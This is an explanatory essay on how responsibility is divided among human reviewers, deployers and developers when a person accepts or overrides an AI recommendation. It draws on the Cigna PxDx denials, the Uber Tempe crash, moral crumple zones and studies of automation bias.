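# Who Is Responsible When a Person Accepts or Overrides an AI Recommendation

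## Accepting, overriding and the kinds of responsibility

Hospitals, banks, insurers and government offices now make many decisions by having an AI system produce a recommendation, which a person with the final say accepts or overrides. The recommendation may be a proposed decision, a score or a flag on one case. The person, called the reviewer, might be a radiologist, loan officer or caseworker. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets the reviewer's workload, screen and authority. The developer is the organisation that built the system. When such a decision harms someone, an investigator, court or regulator must work out how much of the harm each of the three should answer for.

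### What a click proves

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter signed by one of its medical directors that the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna used a matching list called PxDx, much simpler than modern AI, to compare each diagnosis with the tests it accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches. According to internal records, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. An outside reviewer later found van Terheyden's test justified, and Cigna paid.

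Without the internal records, only a signature and a date would remain. Many decision logs contain little more than a name, a time and a click on "accept". Such an entry is good evidence that the named person, or at least someone using their account, was present. It doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the file, what was on the screen, how long they had to read it, or whether clicking "override" would have changed anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the control itself, and warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have stopped a harmful course of action.

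### The four possible results

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) counted all four in an experiment where 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model on every car. Independent car experts had already determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The table gives each result as a share of all decisions, averaged over four equal groups.

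| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer accepts | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental adherence: 15.3% |
| Reviewer overrides | Detrimental override: 20.8% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

Participants who overrode the advice were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. The participants were ordinary car buyers, so these rates can't be applied to radiologists or loan officers. But the experiment is evidence against the common assumption that an override is in itself a sign of good judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

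Investigators rarely see all four results. An investigation usually starts with a complaint or an injury, and so with a wrong recommendation that someone accepted or a right one that someone overrode. Nobody complains about a loan that the bank rightly granted. A corrective override leaves even less evidence, because the harm never happened. Many harmful decisions stay hidden too. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The law narrows the view further, because legal liability arises only once harm has occurred (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, 2023).

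The investigator therefore doesn't know how many wrong recommendations the reviewer saw in total. A reviewer who missed three may have caught none or ninety-seven others, and the three files would look the same either way. In the car experiment, someone who saw only the bad results would have found 36 in every 100 decisions and none of the 10 or so rescues. A reviewer who accepts everything unread also goes unnoticed as long as the system is right.

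### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for a decision may mean different things. Porter and colleagues, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish causal responsibility, legal liability, moral responsibility and role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a job. An investigator needs to start with the reviewer's role and check that it was reasonable. Porter and colleagues ask whether the duty was clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties.

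Another kind of responsibility is the duty to give an account. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI reading of "no fracture", the reading is wrong, and the hospital sends the patient home.

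| Kind | What it asks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Did this person's act contribute to the result? | The radiologist's click helped send the patient home. |
| Moral responsibility | Does this person deserve blame? | The radiologist had time to look at the image and didn't bother. |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | The hospital pays damages for its employee's negligence. |
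| Duty to give an account | Who must explain, and to whom? | The radiologist tells a review board why they accepted the reading. |

Causal responsibility is the easiest of these to establish, but it settles the least. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The radiologist's click passes this test, and the developer's choice of training data and the hospital's decision to allow thirty seconds an image might pass it too. Guidance from NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, provided investigators remember that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia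 of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it.

A party can also be liable without being to blame. In the common law, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. But an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible in this way without having contributed to the harm.

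The Cigna lawsuit concerns the deployer's responsibility. Policyholders sued the insurer, and Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of the case proceed, including a claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members, given its own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. A joint filing from August 2026 gives the trial date as 30 November 2027. A verdict against Cigna would not determine whether any particular doctor deserves blame.

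The duty to give an account can arise without an injury. A manager can ask a caseworker to justify a decision that turned out well. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) divides accountability into the forum's powers to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. Kun sees the purpose of accountability as steering future conduct, with punishment only a means. Logs that record only clicks particularly undermine this kind of accountability, because a reviewer who decided four hundred cases last March and has no other records probably can't give an honest explanation of any one of them.

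According to Porter and colleagues and the usual legal view, an AI system can have causal responsibility but none of the other three kinds. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act differently. Saying that "the system decided" therefore identifies, at most, a cause of the outcome.

### Control and knowledge

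The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that most philosophers think a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and the right kind of awareness of what they were doing. In the entry's main example, John presses a button on a wall that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless.

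Porter and colleagues say the control condition requires that the person could have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome, for example because they were not under duress. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to override, enough time to find a reason to do so, and an override that takes effect. A reviewer who lacked these but is blamed anyway is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

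Philosophers disagree about whether control requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt described an agent, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, another man stood ready to make him do it if he wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, which some philosophers already think rules out responsibility, or leaves Jones some alternative after all. Suppose, similarly, that a reviewer reads a file carelessly and accepts an AI recommendation because they agree with it, unaware that their manager would have reversed any override. On Frankfurt's view, the manager's veto doesn't excuse the carelessness. An investigator therefore has reason to ask why the reviewer accepted the recommendation, as well as what would have happened if they had refused.

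Philosophers have proposed that the knowledge condition requires a person to be aware of what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. A caseworker who believes that "accept" sends a draft to a colleague for checking, when it stops someone's benefits, is not aware of what they are doing.

However, most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person when it is their own fault. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill. Similarly, the reviewer may have left the file unopened or skipped the training session on the system's known errors.

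Philosophers disagree about how far back the fault has to go. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew it was wrong to throw the booklet away when he did it, or if his not knowing that resulted from an earlier fault he committed knowingly. By this standard, a reviewer who never noticed falling into the habit of clicking "accept" might not be to blame at all. Opponents find this far too lenient, because a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though they weren't thinking of the allergy at the time.

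The choice between these views affects what evidence an investigator needs. The strict view requires evidence of what the reviewer was thinking, perhaps months earlier. Philosophers more often ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen. To judge that, it helps a great deal to know what information the reviewer had and how long they had to read it, both of which a deployer can record.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) apply the two conditions to people who supervise AI. They argue that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome and access to the relevant facts, as well as self-control and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who could catch errors but doesn't care enough to try lacks the right intentions.

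Some evidence suggests that people judge themselves in a similar way. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each participant with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and in the last emergency every action ended in a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, and a person can feel responsible without being so. Faas and colleagues see this danger in "pseudo-choices", which give a person options on the screen but no real say, and warn designers against them.

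### Rubber-stamping and real judgment

Rubber-stamping means accepting recommendations without an assessment that could have changed the decision, while real judgment requires an assessment that would have changed it if the case or the quality of the recommendation had been different. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which reviewers question the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. It adds that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is very fluent.

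Neither definition depends on whether the decision was right. A reviewer can rubber-stamp a correct recommendation or accept a wrong one after studying the case properly. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would have done in other circumstances, but a single click records only what they actually did.

A careful reviewer and a careless one can leave the same record. Suppose two loan officers each receive the same sound recommendation to refuse an application. One checks the income figures, looks for a reason to disagree, finds none and clicks "refuse". The other clicks "refuse" without paying attention to the application.

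Researchers who study reliance on AI face the same difficulty, so they ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where the two already match from its measure of reliance, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just agreed with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise measures how often people took the AI's advice using only cases where the advice conflicted with their first decision. Where it had no first decisions, it estimated the effect by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. This comparison gives a group average, so it can't show whether a particular reviewer was paying attention.

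Even an accepted error is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. A rubber-stamper accepts every wrong recommendation, but participants in the car experiment, who had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, also accepted about 61% of the wrong ones. Suppose attentive reviewers in an office did equally badly, and an investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that a given reviewer was rubber-stamping. One accepted error would raise that probability to only about 62%.

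Some deployers collect less information about acceptances than about overrides. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. According to a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. That may well be true, but an official who accepts a recommendation doesn't have to explain why, whether they studied the file or never opened it.

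## Did the reviewer have real control?

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been careless, or may have had no realistic way of catching the error. Investigators who start from the harm can easily mistake a lack of control for carelessness, because the reviewer is the person closest to the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation for working properly.

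Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let water drain away, and a routine test two days earlier had left other valves closed, which blocked the backup supply. Nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

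Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks after learning about the clogged pipe, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had left out gauges the operators needed. A presidential commission described many of these problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

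The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own control stick, so for a time one pushed forward while the other unknowingly pulled back. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but hadn't reached this aircraft. French investigators listed the equipment, the training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American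 news reports led with the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the takeover itself, so when that goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A hospital leaves the same gap when it tests only the diagnostic model and relies on "the doctor's final say" for everything else.

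The concept is easy to apply too broadly. Elish doesn't claim that operators are innocent or that automation is a mistake, and notes that highly automated flying has become much safer. Not every accident has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. The paper covers how the public sees blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Elish chose a handful of well-known accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. An investigator should check each case for a crumple zone rather than assume there is one.

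### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, but that charges against Vasquez were possible. Elish, who had only a preliminary account of the crash, saw signs of another moral crumple zone.

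The final account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It contains plenty of evidence against Uber, which both developed and deployed the system. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then did not brake for a full second, a delay Uber had added to deal with false alarms. The warning to the operator therefore sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

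Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

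The evidence about Vasquez is also strong. She had completed a three-week training programme, which included practice with dummies representing jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber banned phone use at the wheel. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. She was looking there for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

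The NTSB then asked what an attentive driver could have done. It measured from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened after a curve, because a person might not have noticed Herzberg as early as the sensors had. From that point, a driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view.

The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and the state's lax oversight. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The NTSB's finding of probable cause does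 not assign blame or legal liability.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone. They also argued that a crash would eventually happen once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only". On 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

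Vasquez had enough control in the last four seconds to prevent the death, so it would be wrong to call her a moral crumple zone based on those seconds. The term fits the whole shift better, because Uber gave one person a long watching task of a kind that people do badly, removed the colleague and the emergency brakes that might have compensated for a lapse, and rarely checked whether she was watching. She was at fault, but she was also the only party to face a criminal charge.

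### How much fault goes to the operator

When a machine hands a task to a person and something goes wrong, people seem to blame the person under almost any circumstances. Avery tested this on Americans eligible for jury service in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. In the first experiment, 30 participants each read 16 reports of crashes in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and whether the crash came soon after the handoff or at least half an hour later. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

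The average was 12.5, and even the highest-scoring report averaged below 28. Two further groups of 30 rated the driver against the AI's developers or the company that created it. Their averages were 12.5 and 15.4. Avery tested another 35 people and found no significant difference between questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability.

Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias". "Bias" may be the wrong word for some of the reports, since a driver who has had the wheel for half an hour may well deserve most of the blame, and Avery had no independent measure of the right answer. But the 16 combinations also included out-of-practice drivers who took over in a torrential rainstorm shortly before the crash. Participants blamed even those drivers more than the AI, although research on handoffs suggests that few people could have done much better.

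The next experiment is closer to the work of a reviewer and gives better evidence of bias. Its 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half read that the recommendation came from an AI system, and half that it came from a human expert. On the same scale, with 0 now standing for the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the judge's conduct can't explain the difference of about nine points.

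Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of deserving blame. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63 out of 100, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to whoever they rated higher. This is only a correlation, but it would help explain why a person who accepts an AI's advice gets more of the blame than one who accepts a human expert's.

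In a final experiment with 80 people, half also read about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average rating was 49.4, close to equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the others. The added text said plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. Still, the result gives investigators a reason to establish a reviewer's working conditions before judging the reviewer.

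### A check for real control

The six questions below cover those conditions. The last column applies them to Vasquez in the seconds before the crash.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | The Uber operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the reviewer have authority to decide otherwise? | Written rules, and what happened to earlier overrides | Yes. She could take control at any moment. |
| Was there enough time for the case? | Opening and decision times, the length of the queue, the time colleagues need | Yes. She had 1.9 seconds to start braking after the curve. |
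| Could the reviewer get at the underlying facts? | A reconstruction of the screen, and access rights on that day | Yes. The road was lit and her view was clear. |
| Was the reviewer competent? | Training records, recent work without the system, warnings about its known errors | Yes. She had trained for three weeks and knew the route. |
| Was there a usable alternative? | A trial run of an override from start to finish | Yes. She could brake or steer. |
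| Could the reviewer disagree without a penalty? | Targets, appraisals, and the treatment of colleagues who overrode | Yes. Taking over was part of the job. |

It is easy to prove that a reviewer had formal authority to override the AI, but that is weak evidence of real control. An investigator should take a sample of earlier overrides and follow each one to the final decision. If a manager reversed most of them, the reviewer could in practice only make suggestions. If there were no overrides, the investigator needs to ask the manager how one would have been handled.

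Sometimes the reviewer clearly had too little time. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged. In less extreme cases, the investigator can time several colleagues on similar files without telling them which recommendation was wrong. The queue also matters, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one difficult case may have ten fewer minutes for the next five cases.

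To establish which underlying facts the reviewer could see, the investigator needs the screen as it was on the day, in the version of the software then in use. The Three Mile Island operators were looking at their instruments, but the instruments didn't show the water level. A loan officer can't use a payslip to catch a wrong credit recommendation if the payslip is in a system they can't open. If they could have opened it with one click and didn't, that is evidence against them.

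A reviewer's competence can fade. The junior pilots of Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, where they monitored the systems more than they flew by hand. A radiologist who has read every scan for three years with the AI's answer already on the screen may be in a similar position, even if they are fully certified. The reviewer's control also depends on whether anyone told them what kinds of error the system makes. The deployer or developer may have known for months that it misses a certain type of fracture and not passed that on.

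An alternative to the AI's recommendation is usable only if the reviewer can carry it out. For example, a caseworker who doubts a recommendation to stop someone's benefits may want to keep paying while they ask for documents. If the screen offers only "stop" and "continue for twelve months", they can't do that. The best way to find out whether reviewers have usable alternatives is to sit at a reviewer's desk and try to override a recommendation.

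Penalties for overriding a recommendation are often too small to appear in any disciplinary record. For example, officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool have to write an explanation only when they reject its recommendation, so an official with sixty cases to finish by five o'clock has a reason to accept. An investigator is likely to learn more from staff messages and appraisal forms than from the official policy on disagreement.

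When the answer to one of these questions is "no", the investigator should find out who was responsible for that. Lack of training counts against the deployer if it offered none, and against the reviewer if they skipped what was offered. Whether the reviewer complained also matters. A caseworker who told a manager in writing that the caseload made proper checks impossible is much less responsible than one who knew this and kept quiet.

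The six questions also need separate answers for the moment of decision and for the whole period of work. Vasquez passes all six for the final seconds, but the answers about Uber's staffing and supervision are much worse for the shift and the months before it. Anyone who reads only the table's last column would miss that.

### Does a human reviewer shield the system?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) thinks the problem starts with the rules that call for human reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree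 with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice.

Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Police officers in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Explanations of an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also supports this objection.

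The second objection is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring a reviewer makes a poor system look safe enough to use. Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it may only support decisions the judge would have made anyway, since it can improve decisions only by changing some of them. Green argues that if the court didn't trust COMPAS to do that, judges should not have been using it.

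A reviewer also gives leaders and vendors someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they had chosen a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. The detective's responsibility depends a good deal on whether the detective had been told this, because anyone who knew that nearly every match was false had an excellent reason to check this one.

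Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that professionals accept a duty to check when they take the job. A decades-old US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. Elish cites this rule as an example of responsibility not keeping up with the spread of control, but also calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. Excusing professionals might also make them less careful. If a hospital promised never to hold the AI's mistakes against its radiologists, some would probably look at the images less closely, and patients would lose a check that doesn't depend on the software.

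The Uber case partly supports this reply. Automation does make operators less attentive, but if that fully excused them, it would also excuse the next operator who watches television at the wheel. Yet the threat of punishment didn't achieve much by itself, since operators who rarely expected a check had little reason to fear it. Uber treated phone use as grounds for dismissal, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking the rule in occasional checks of the recordings. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

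To excuse a particular reviewer, someone who takes Green's side has to show that an attentive reviewer with the same screen, time and training would probably have missed the error too, or that an override would have changed nothing. Research showing that people are generally bad at catching errors isn't enough. Green's broader claim, that human oversight shields organisations, needs evidence that those organisations would have faced more scrutiny without a reviewer to blame. The Uber prosecution fits the claim but can't prove it, because nobody knows whether prosecutors would have charged the company if the driver's seat had been empty.

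Anyone who holds the reviewer to the duty has to show that the reviewer could have fulfilled it. The best evidence would be that colleagues caught similar errors under the same conditions. For example, Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The argument that excusing reviewers makes them less careful also needs evidence, because fear of blame might make reviewers check more carefully, but it might also lead them to override sound recommendations or pass difficult cases to someone else.

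## Automation bias and the reviewer's sense of agency

A reviewer who has the authority, time and training to catch a wrong recommendation may still accept it. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. People who work with automated systems can also lose some of their sense of agency, the feeling that they control their actions and the results. A lawyer defending the reviewer could cite either finding, so an investigator needs to know how strong the evidence is for each.

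### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists call following a wrong automated instruction a commission error, for example when a radiologist reports a nonexistent tumour that the AI marked. An omission error happens when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the radiologist misses a fracture that the AI left unmarked. Investigators can easily overlook omission errors because the file may contain no accepted recommendation.

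*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, tested whether people overlook events that an automated aid misses and whether they obey the aid when it is wrong. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it overlooked 0.2. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students obeyed it 3.9 times on average. Only one student never obeyed, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six times.

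Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An AI system could likewise improve a hospital's average results while its staff began to make errors they would not have made alone.

### Effort, trust and workload

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two explanations for automation bias from the research. The first is that people save effort by relying on the system's ready answer, so they search less for evidence of their own and don't read evidence that contradicts the answer. The second is that people misplace their trust. They may read the contrary evidence and still give the machine's answer more weight than it deserves.

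Skitka's results fit the first account better. The students with the aid relied on it too much even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

But trust matters in other settings. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's record. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate labelled as an AI's. The same advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference. These participants had already formed a view from the evidence, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

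Past accuracy probably strengthens both tendencies. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every case learns 98 times that the check was unnecessary. Trusting the system is then reasonable on average, but its errors may cluster in one kind of case, where it is less accurate than its overall rate suggests.

Workload and system design also affect automation bias. According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. But the bias also appears in people with only one task, such as reading a scan, so a light workload is weak evidence that a reviewer was free of it. In a prescribing simulation with 120 final-year medical students, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% even in the simpler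 scenarios.

### The cockpit study

The best-known figures on commission errors come from Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), which compared flight crews using two types of electronic checklist with crews using a paper one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. Only 25% made the same error with the paper checklist. Aviation Today (2000) gives the same percentages.

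Those percentages may rest on very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe a NASA simulation in which twelve airline crews used two electronic checklists and a paper one. If the engine results came from the same crews, and the researchers divided them evenly, 75% would mean three crews out of four and 25% would mean one. A difference of two crews could easily arise by chance. Mosier and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that such checklists discourage crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. The study is historically important, but its figures are weak evidence of how often today's professionals follow wrong advice.

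Aviation Today also describes an experiment in which a cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A reviewer who tells an investigator "I always check the scan before I accept" may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

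### Doctors and evaluators with current AI

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

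Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. In 17 of those 48, or about 35%, the physician gave up the right answer. This happened mostly when the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA (15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it).

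The numbers are small, and they don't prove that the citations caused the reversals, because physicians already persuaded by CORA may have been more likely to see support in its sources. In this experiment CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and those would probably make fewer errors. Still, these physicians had just judged the sources, so their errors didn't come simply from failing to check.

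In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts moved from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7% of the 560 estimates. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. If the same holds elsewhere, a rushed reviewer may give in to wrong advice no more often than an unhurried one, but make a larger error when it happens.

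A rate like that 7% is easy to misread because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. Counted the same way, the 17 reversals in the CORA experiment would come to 2.3% of decisions instead of 35%. To measure how well people resist wrong advice, an investigator needs the rate among cases where the advice was wrong and the person began with the right answer.

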